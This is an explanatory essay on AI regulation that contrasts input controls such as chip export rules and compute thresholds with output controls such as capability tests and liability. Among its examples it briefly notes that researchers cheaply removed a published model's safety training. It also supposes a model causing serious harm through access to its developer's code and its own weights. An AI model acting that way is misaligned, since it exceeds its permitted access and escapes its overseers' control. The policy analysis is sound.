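# Input controls versus output controls in regulating AI

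## What counts as an input control and what counts as an output control

A government trying to prevent harm can regulate either what people need for the harmful activity or what the activity produces. Fisheries managers call the first approach input controls and the second output controls. The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) describes input controls as limits on fishing effort, such as the number of boats or their days at sea, and output controls as limits on the catch.

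An input control on AI restricts or monitors something that developers need to produce an AI system. The best-known example is the American restriction on selling Chinese organisations the high-end data-centre chips that train and run AI models. An output control concerns what a finished model can do, what people do with it, or the harm that follows. Examples would be a ban on releasing any model that fails a safety test, or a rule that makes a developer pay for damage. Many real and proposed AI rules fit neither description neatly. The literature on pollution helps to classify them, because scholars in that field had worked through the same difficulty by 2000.

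### Where to regulate a polluter

Richards (2000), in *Framing Environmental Policy Instrument Choice*, classified the tools that governments use against pollution along several dimensions, including who decides how to cut it, who bears the cost, and the familiar choice between inputs and outputs. Richards thought it more informative to ask how closely the thing the regulator measures tracks the thing the regulator wants to change. The amount and type of fuel burned predict carbon dioxide emissions very accurately, so a regulator can measure fuel instead with almost no loss of accuracy. For carbon absorbed by forests, however, even field measurements, often the most direct method available, leave a wide range of uncertainty. Richards added in a footnote that emissions are themselves a proxy for the damage they cause, which is what people care about but is harder to measure.

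Keohane (2000) replied to that article in *Evaluating Instruments of Environmental Policy* and expanded the two-way choice into a chain. The chain starts with the technology a plant uses, runs through its inputs, its emissions, the concentration of pollutant in the surrounding air and people's exposure to it, and ends with damage to their health. A rule can apply at any link, and Keohane called the chosen link the "locus of regulation".

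Controls applied later in the chain target the damage more closely. Two power stations with equal emissions can do unequal harm if one is upwind of a city, so a charge on concentrations at particular places would be more accurate than a charge on emissions. A tax on the damage itself, such as a charge for each fish killed, would be more accurate still, but it would be unworkable because nobody could trace a given dead fish to the polluter responsible. Keohane's regulator therefore weighs how closely each link correlates with the damage against how much it costs to administer a control there, and the best link differs from one problem to the next.

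His main example is sulphur in coal. A tax on the sulphur content of coal is easy to run because the regulator needs to track only the coal a power station burns, not the gas leaving its chimney, which is harder to track. But the tax gives the operator fewer ways to respond. Suppose a station burns coal containing 1,000 tonnes of sulphur a year, and the tax is $300 per tonne of sulphur. The operator can switch to low-sulphur coal, which costs $400 for each tonne of sulphur avoided, or install a scrubber, a device that strips sulphur from the flue gas, for $250 a tonne. For simplicity, assume that either method removes all the sulphur.

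If the tax falls on sulphur in the fuel, switching fuel costs $400 a tonne and saves $300 in tax, so the operator does not switch. Scrubbing costs $250 a tonne, but it doesn't change the sulphur in the fuel, so the operator would still owe the whole tax. The operator therefore does neither, pays $300,000 a year in tax and pollutes as much as before. If the tax falls on emissions, each tonne scrubbed costs $250 and saves $300, so the operator installs the scrubber. The government could instead force the switch by raising the fuel tax above $400, but the clean-up would then cost $400,000 a year instead of $250,000. The fuel tax would still be the better choice if monitoring the chimney cost at least $150,000 a year more than monitoring the coal.

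For carbon, monitoring costs are the deciding reason to regulate the input. Keohane observed that most climate proposals tax the carbon in fuel and don't measure emissions. This is partly because the two are tightly correlated, as Richards had pointed out, but Keohane gave at least as much weight to the enormous cost of monitoring every individual user of fossil fuel, including car owners. He would still tax the fuel even if a device for removing carbon dioxide after combustion became widely available. The device would loosen the correlation, as the scrubber does for sulphur, but monitoring all those small emitters would be as hard as ever. An imperfect proxy can therefore be the right thing to regulate when a better measurement is impractical.

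### The corresponding chain for AI

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list three technical inputs to AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data is the material from which a model learns. Algorithms are the procedures for processing the data, including the model's design. Compute is the computing power that runs those procedures, and the term also covers the hardware that supplies it. Skilled people have to combine the three, and Sastry and colleagues count talent as a secondary input.

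Training is the process by which a model learns from large amounts of data, and it takes more compute than any other stage of development. Training compute is the total number of operations in that process, which researchers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Developers then usually refine the model with further rounds of training that take much less compute. Inference is running the trained model, for example when a chatbot answers a question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but models produce so many answers that inference accounts for most AI compute overall. Sastry and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90% of its AI workload.

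With these terms, Keohane's chain has an AI counterpart:

| Link | A rule that could apply there |
|---|---|
| Chips | Forbid the sale of advanced AI chips to certain buyers |
| Data centres | Make owners report large clusters of chips |
| Training run | Set a compute cap, an amount of compute that a developer may not exceed |
| Model and its capabilities | Require a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do, before release |
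| Use | Forbid a particular application |
| Harm | Make the responsible company pay compensation |

Rules at the first three links are input controls, and rules at the last three are output controls. Most discussion of inputs is about compute, but data is an input too. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) recommends that regulators concentrate on inputs, by which it mainly means the data that goes into an AI system while it operates.

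Keohane's trade-off also applies to AI. Chips are physical objects that a regulator can count and a seller can withhold, and Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on properties like these. But chips are only distantly connected to harm, and most never contribute to any. Capabilities are much more closely connected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that a rule based on capabilities and risks would be more direct, but objects on practical grounds that developers often discover what a system can do only after training or even deploying it. Regulating harms themselves brings back the problem of the dead fish, since someone has to connect an injury with a model and with the company or user responsible.

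Safeguards are the AI counterpart of the scrubber. A flat restriction on chip sales denies the same chips to a developer with excellent safeguards as to a developer with none. It therefore gives developers no reason to make a model safer in ways that don't reduce their need for chips. Whether this matters depends on how good the safeguards are and whether a regulator could verify them.

Training compute is a less reliable guide to a model's capability than fuel is to carbon emissions. Chemistry fixes how much carbon dioxide a tonne of a given fuel will yield, whereas Sastry and colleagues themselves describe training compute as only a high-level proxy for capability. Better algorithms also keep changing how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

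### Two other distinctions

Whether a rule controls inputs or outputs is a separate question from whether it is ex ante or ex post, though people often confuse the two. An ex ante rule, such as a licence requirement, applies before harm occurs, while an ex post rule, typically liability, applies afterwards. Chip restrictions are ex ante input controls, which may be why the two distinctions seem to coincide. But a compulsory capability evaluation before release is also ex ante, and it is an output control. Ex post rules can also depend on inputs. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* proposes a liability scheme that sorts cases partly by where harm arises among inputs such as data and retraining.

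Ex post rules also shape behaviour in advance. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from the US National Academies' study of safety rules in high-hazard industries, gives the example of wet-floor signs, which cleaners put out because an accident would bring liability.

The same chapter adapts a grid from Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who sat on the study's committee. One side of the grid separates rules that require an action (means) from rules that require a result (ends). The other separates rules that target one contributor to a problem (micro) from rules that direct the firm's attention to the problem as a whole (macro). The labels in the four cells below are the ones Coglianese used when he presented the study to pipeline regulators in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2019).

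| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Prescriptive: install a particular type of valve | Performance-based: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level |
| Macro | Management-based: establish and carry out a safety management programme | General duty or liability: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

The distinction between means and ends only partly overlaps with the distinction between inputs and outputs. For example, one rule might order a developer to use a specified evaluation to test whether a finished AI model helps with biological weapons, and another might forbid the release of any model that does. The first commands a means and the second an end, yet both are output controls because they apply to the model and what it can do. The grid classifies rules by the form of the command, not by the locus of regulation, which is the point in the chain at which the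 command applies.

A rule that sets a result can also dictate the method in practice. The 1977 amendments to the American Clean Air Act required power stations to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by a given percentage, which reads like a performance standard. Keohane explains that only a scrubber could achieve that percentage, so stations effectively had to install one however little sulphur they emitted. Coglianese points out more generally that a rule about ends gives no more flexibility than a rule about means if there is only one way to reach the end. Similarly, an AI safety test that developers could pass only by using one technique would effectively require that technique.

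### Hard cases

A trained model is the output of training and an input to everything a company later builds on it. A rule against publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, therefore looks like an output control to the developer and an input control to a start-up that hoped to adapt the model. Sastry and colleagues list the trained model as the output when they compare the parts of the training process, which is sensible when considering how to govern the making of AI systems. But compute is used twice, first for training and again for inference. A chip restriction affects both uses, while a limit on training compute does not restrict inference. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that developers increasingly gain capability during inference.

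Compute thresholds cause particular confusion. A compute threshold, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a developer or a model. It measures an input, so writers often group it with chip restrictions under "compute governance". In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues distinguish two reasons for measuring compute. A regulator can measure hardware, by counting chips and their operations per second, to govern the hardware itself. Or a regulator can measure how much compute went into a particular model and use the figure only to decide whether other rules apply, which need not involve compute. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a threshold of this second kind as a regulatory trigger.

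The figure of 10^26 FLOP can serve as a cap or as a threshold. A cap forbids any larger training run, while a threshold allows it but imposes a requirement, such as a test for dangerous capabilities. If a developer wanted to use twice that amount on a model that would turn out to be harmless, the cap would prevent the model from being built, whereas the threshold would make the developer pay for an unnecessary test. Neither rule would catch a dangerous model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Compute is an equally poor guide to danger in both cases, but misjudging a harmless model has far worse consequences when the rule withholds the input.

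A compute threshold that triggers testing is best described as an output control with an input trigger. If crossing the threshold means that the developer must obtain a licence before training begins, the rule is also an input control, because it withholds compute until the regulator agrees. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests another combination, in which only firms that take part in a regulatory scheme can obtain the latest chips. Access to chips then gives firms a reason to comply with the scheme's duties, which can concern outputs.

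A duty to write and publish a safety plan is neither an input control nor an output control, because it withholds no input and sets no limit on what a model may do. In Coglianese's grid, it is management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) defines this as directing organisations to plan towards public goals while leaving them flexibility in how to reach them. From cases in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, the paper concludes that this approach can work well where firms differ greatly and outputs are hard to monitor. Both conditions plausibly hold for AI, and *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends management-based regulation for AI, arguing that fixed regulatory barriers are unrealistic for the technology.

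A duty to publish a plan is an information duty as well as a planning duty. Richards kept information duties separate from his tools for cutting pollution because they remedy a lack of information. The National Academies classify a disclosure rule by its purpose. They call it prescriptive if it exists to inform consumers, and management-based if it exists to make a firm face its own contribution to the problem. Enforcement can also change the classification. If a developer promises in its plan to hold back any model that passes a certain level of capability, and the law penalises developers who break their plans, the promise works as an output control with a limit that the developer chose.

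## Restricting chips and computing power directly

Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for controlling an AI input. They argue that who can build the most capable models depends more on compute than on any other input, and that governments can control compute more easily than the alternatives. Separately, they argue that regulating deployment alone would leave the worst risks uncovered.

### Why compute rather than another input

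The first premise draws on the history of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more on ever larger clusters of chips. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task falls by a roughly constant proportion each time compute doubles, a pattern they call a scaling law. But scaling laws are less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire the particular skills that regulators worry about.

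To support the second premise, Sastry and colleagues point to four properties of compute. It is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large building with a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip that led the market in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can recall a published algorithm, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their performance. Finally, a few companies dominate its supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

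Sastry and colleagues then rate the other inputs, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on the same properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

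These ratings are judgements, not measurements. They also cover only one side of Keohane's trade-off, the ease of administering a control.

### What compute lets a regulator do

Sastry and colleagues argue that control over compute would strengthen three capacities, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. A government could make cloud companies report their largest customers, or join an international registry that tracks who owns each AI chip from the factory onwards. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 made companies report the location and computing power of very large clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

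Allocation means changing who gets compute and for what. Governments already do this when they build public supercomputers for researchers. They could also favour defensive projects, such as protecting against dangerous uses of AI, or slow the whole field down.

Enforcement means responding when someone breaks a rule. A cloud company could refuse compute to a developer that has not submitted the results of a safety audit. More ambitious schemes would build the rule into the chip. A chip might communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of others, so that its owner could not link thousands of chips into a cluster large enough for frontier training. Alternatively, it might run only while it holds a digital licence that the regulator renews. Sastry and colleagues also consider chips that would start a very large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically,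 as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them.

The co-authors call these chip-level schemes highly speculative and disagree about which of their proposals would be desirable. The schemes are attractive because they could be more precise than current export controls. Officials cannot see what a buyer does with a chip, so export controls target countries and companies, which blocks harmless research too. A licence inside the chip could block a type of use instead.

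### Why rules on deployment might not be enough

In most industries, governments regulate the product by banning the sale of goods that fail a standard or by making manufacturers pay for injuries. Sastry and colleagues expect AI to have similar rules, but they see two gaps.

One argument for restricting chips directly is that a regulator cannot reliably find every copy of a model. Running a copy may take only a few dozen chips, and anyone who has the weights can pass them on. Even if a company keeps its weights private, hackers or a spy on its staff can steal them, and a criminal group or hostile state that steals them has little to fear from a domestic regulator.

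The harm a model causes can also be out of proportion to the size of its deployment. If one user got a model to design a new pathogen, the design could spread worldwide even from a very small deployment. A regulator that concentrated on models with millions of users or models that control power grids could miss this risk. Sastry and colleagues add that a model could cause serious harm while only its developer was using it, perhaps with access to the company's code and even its own weights.

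They conclude that governments should supplement deployment rules with rules on development. Those rules need not restrict chips. They could require a capability evaluation before anyone, including the developer, uses a model, or impose a duty to guard the weights. Compute is relevant because a regulator has to know about a training run before it can impose any duty on it, and Sastry and colleagues think compute is the most feasible input to track. The risk of theft also weakens chip controls, because a thief who takes the weights doesn't need the chips that trained the model.

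### Objections and guardrails

Some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. Small changes to an existing model can also create risks. With $200 and one chip, researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls cannot address such cases and that other policies are needed.

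Better hardware gradually weakens compute controls. As chips improve, more people can afford any given amount of compute, and better algorithms have a similar effect. The total supply is also growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Sastry and colleagues reply that as long as more compute keeps producing better models, only a few companies will be able to build the best ones, and regulators can watch those companies. This works if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but less well if a fixed level of capability is enough to help someone build a weapon, because that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. In that case compute controls can delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it, and Sastry and colleagues want society to use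 the delay to build defences.

Monitoring computation could also invade privacy. One proposed safeguard is to leave consumer hardware and small users unmonitored, which would exempt nearly everyone. In 2022, data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Enough cloud compute for a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million at the prices of the time. Trade secrets are harder to protect, since a regulator's records of who is training what would be an obvious target for spies.

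Concentration of power is a more serious worry. Officials who can switch off chips remotely or veto training runs might use that power against rivals or critics, and hackers might try to take over the controls. Sastry and colleagues recommend safeguards such as judicial review, whistleblower protections and public reports, written into law where possible. These safeguards would help most in countries whose governments already respect such limits.

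Capping the computing power that American developers use would probably require an act of Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the chip restrictions, covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. It doesn't obviously give anyone power over what an American company trains on chips in America. Biden's order relied on a different statute, the Defense Production Act, and used it to demand information, not to cap compute.

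The most important guardrail is a limit on when compute controls are used. Because these controls also burden harmless projects, Sastry and colleagues would reserve them for risks that justify control in advance, chiefly harms so large that no company could pay for them afterwards. A risk of mass-casualty weapons could meet that test, but faulty hiring software would not, and liability or a fine could deal with it.

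### How far anyone can verify reported compute

Counting the chips in a building is much easier than finding out what they have computed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on compute. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers reported.

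Some checks are ready now. Cloud companies' billing records show how much computing power a customer used, though not what the customer bought from other providers. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when users cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

A secure meter on the chip would be harder to fool. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. The tools that rival states would most need for a treaty are therefore the least mature. Ansari thinks these tools need not be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can tell when someone has tampered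 with them, which is the standard that nuclear inspectors work to.

Meters don't help with chips that inspectors don't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the first part of an international agreement to fail would be finding hidden facilities. They expect that inspectors could still track new chips and supervise known facilities, with complete shutdown as a last resort.

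Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. If those chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, they could perform 10^25 operations in about 39 days. A site half that size, too small for satellites to spot reliably, would need about 11 weeks. The smaller site would need more than two years to perform 10^26 operations, so hiding a run of that size is much less practical.

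Sales records and company documents help trace chips, but they leave gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining chips, roughly 3.4 million, belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Compute is therefore highly detectable at the largest sites, but if the regulatory threshold falls, regulators would also have to find smaller amounts of compute, which are harder to detect.

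### American chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls and changed them substantially in 2026.

In January, BIS relaxed these controls. It had been refusing licences for these chips by default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers. More powerful chips are still refused by default.

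A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November tightened the controls on renting chips. Chinese companies had been able to use chips in other countries' data centres because BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) presented the new rule as bringing remote access into line with physical shipment. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.

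"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), describes two further changes. Because of the risk of diversion, the rule extends input controls by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. It also formally abolishes most of a January 2025 rule that BIS had stopped enforcing, including an output control, the export category for AI model weights.

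Large numbers of chips have reached China despite the controls. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half. These estimates are uncertain, but even the low ones qualify the claim that chips are excludable. Whoever holds a chip can easily deny it to others, but a government has to rely on every later holder to do so.

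Chinese developers nevertheless have far less compute than American ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives two estimates of the country's total. One is 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and access to Western clouds, and the other is 2.8 million.

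China's domestic production has not filled the gap. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese chips in 2025 were prone to defects and split among many developers, which made large-scale training much harder, though not impossible.

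These figures make it plausible that the controls have held Chinese developers back, but they don't isolate the effect. China's share of compute might have fallen anyway as American companies spent more, and a shortage of chips doesn't show how capable Chinese models are, let alone how much harm has been avoided. The controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which, if it succeeds, will end the concentration that makes chip controls possible.

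### Comparisons with drug precursors and uranium

Economists have measured the effect of an input control more directly in the illegal drug trade. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied an American crackdown on precursors, the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors used by methamphetamine producers nationwide. Dobkin and Nicosia compared conditions before and after the shutdown, using price and purity data along with hospital, treatment and arrest records from California.

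The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50% and admissions for drug treatment by 35%, although Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. But the price returned to its original level within four months, and purity and admissions were close to their earlier levels within 18 months.

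The precursor supply was concentrated, as the chip supply is, and the effect still faded because producers found other sources. An input control lasts longer when the input is harder to replace, and chips look much harder to replace than precursors, since ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But chips look worse in another respect. People use up a drug, so a shortage of precursors soon becomes a shortage of the drug. Cutting off new chips leaves developers with their old chips, which keep working for years, and the models already trained on them, which can last indefinitely.

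Sastry and colleagues prefer to compare compute with uranium. Enriching uranium and training a frontier model both require scarce equipment and large investments, and both can lead to safe or harmful products. Governments have tracked nuclear material for decades with inspections, records and export controls. Compute may be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in its supply chain have a single manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has at least six.

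They also acknowledge where the comparison fails. Uranium is radioactive, which helps inspectors detect it at borders and check what it is, whereas a smuggled chip gives off no radiation. Enriched uranium also has a fairly narrow range of uses, while a capable model has a very wide one. The most important difference is that someone who obtains a model's weights already has the finished product and needs only enough compute to run it, whereas a state that obtains the design of a nuclear weapon still needs the fissile material to build one.

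## Using training compute to decide which models are regulated

Unlike a chip restriction, a compute threshold starts from a count of the operations that go into training a particular model.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the arithmetic with Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations would take roughly 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips running for ten weeks, and reaching 10^26 would take ten times as many chip-weeks. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 30% of full speed the 10^25 run would need about 177,000 chip-weeks. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using what they call an optimistic rental price.

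### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish transparency reports and report safety incidents; the largest developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
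| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | File disclosures and report safety incidents; the largest developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

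The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, though the developer can try to rebut this. Heim and Koessler explain that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of users and the quality of its training data.

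California's SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the original training run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes SB 53 as a retreat from SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have regulated developers' operations more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

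New York's legislature originally combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that computing costs exceed $100 million. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders agreed to replace the cost test with California's $500 million revenue test. The final act also copies California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But it gives developers 72 hours to disclose a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

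### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds for the limited purpose of picking out models that deserve a closer look. They argue that regulators should then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. The developer might have to take a few precautions immediately, such as securing the model's weights, but could drop them if the model proved safe. Rules on copyright, discriminatory hiring software and liability would not depend on compute.

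Supporters of compute thresholds base their case largely on timing and cost. A developer can estimate training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, so it can put security in place before there is a model to steal. A cloud company can confirm the estimate without seeing the design or the data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and start-ups. A compute threshold is also harder to game than a capability test. A developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model, but it could build a model that does badly on a capability test and still has the skill.

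The weakness of using training compute is that it is only an indirect indicator of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler add an intermediate step, the training error that scaling laws describe. Even a perfect measure of capability would not be enough to determine the risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what resources they have and how well society can defend itself.

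Koessler and colleagues would use training compute to identify models for scrutiny, and capability to decide when safety measures are needed, which may include pausing development. Ideally, decisions would be based on risk itself, meaning the probability and severity of harm, as in American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough for that, so Koessler and colleagues would mainly use limits on risk to help set capability thresholds.

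The logic resembles Keohane's argument for taxing fuel. Heim and Koessler add that cruder measures should carry lighter and more provisional duties. Light duties reduce the burden on harmless models caught by mistake, but they do nothing about dangerous models below the threshold, so a threshold has to be judged mainly by how many dangerous models it misses.

### Objections from Hooker and Ball

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticised the whole approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds do not account for capability a model gains while running. Hooker also warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete.

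Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks a threshold's use as a filter and misdescribes the laws that use one. They agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, and cite Hooker on the point. Their reply answers the objection that compute is too crude, because a filter needn't be precise if better tests follow. It answers less well the objection that thresholds become obsolete, since there they rely on a prediction that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual.

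Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, objected to the incentives that compute thresholds create. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he compared them with American banking rules that become stricter as a bank grows. Banks generally want to grow despite the rules, but developers already try to cut compute because it is an expense, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

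Ball also thought that regulators would face a bad choice as efficiency improved. If they raised the threshold to keep pace with the largest models, they would regulate only the biggest companies, while smaller ones soon reached the same capabilities with less compute. If they left it at 10^26, it would eventually cover much of the industry. Ball saw little value in regulating only the biggest companies, since they already took safety seriously. That is a weak reason to leave them alone, because governments may want to check what companies report about their own models, as Heim and Koessler point out. Ball was still willing to keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs, which is close to what California and New York later enacted.

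### How well training compute predicts capability now

If better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by *r* each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 after *t* years, where *r*^*t* = 10, so *t* = log 10 ÷ log *r*. If *r* is 3, *t* is about 2.1 years.

Threefold is at the low end of current estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. At tenfold, the same fall would take one year, and at sixtyfold, just under seven months. These rates are for training a model. The price of running one falls partly for other reasons, such as cheaper chips, so its rate of decline is not a substitute for *r*.

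Because the range is so wide, a regulator who wanted to lower the threshold on a fixed schedule would not know how fast to lower it. One alternative is "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in method. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now. Researchers disagree about which performance test to base the adjustment on, and a developer could make the adjustment only after training.

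A training-compute threshold can quickly begin to miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 and a smaller version of it, both trained to reason at length before answering. A few months later o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think it unlikely that training either small model took enough compute to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations.

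Developers can also make small models more capable through distillation, which means training them on the output of larger ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, lists distillation among the practices that make training compute hard to count. The small model's own training may use little compute, even though its abilities depend on the much larger training run that produced the original model. A company that distils its own large model probably has a regulated model already, so the regulator knows about the company, but one that trains on a rival's output might escape notice altogether.

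Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds, has also changed the count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long initial run, because later refinement usually added about 1% to the total. By July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that work after pre-training took 10–20% of all training compute, a share that many observers expected to grow. If a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, and later training makes up 20% of the total, the full count is about 1.06 × 10^26. California's method, which includes later training, would cover this model, while Heim and Koessler's would not. California's choice looks better on this evidence, although, as Heim and Koessler note, many companies may fine-tune the same model, and recounting each version would be burdensome.

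Inference is harder to account for, because capability gained during inference doesn't increase training compute under any of these methods. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they have longer to work on them. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but they would put the second model a factor of ten below even the EU threshold.

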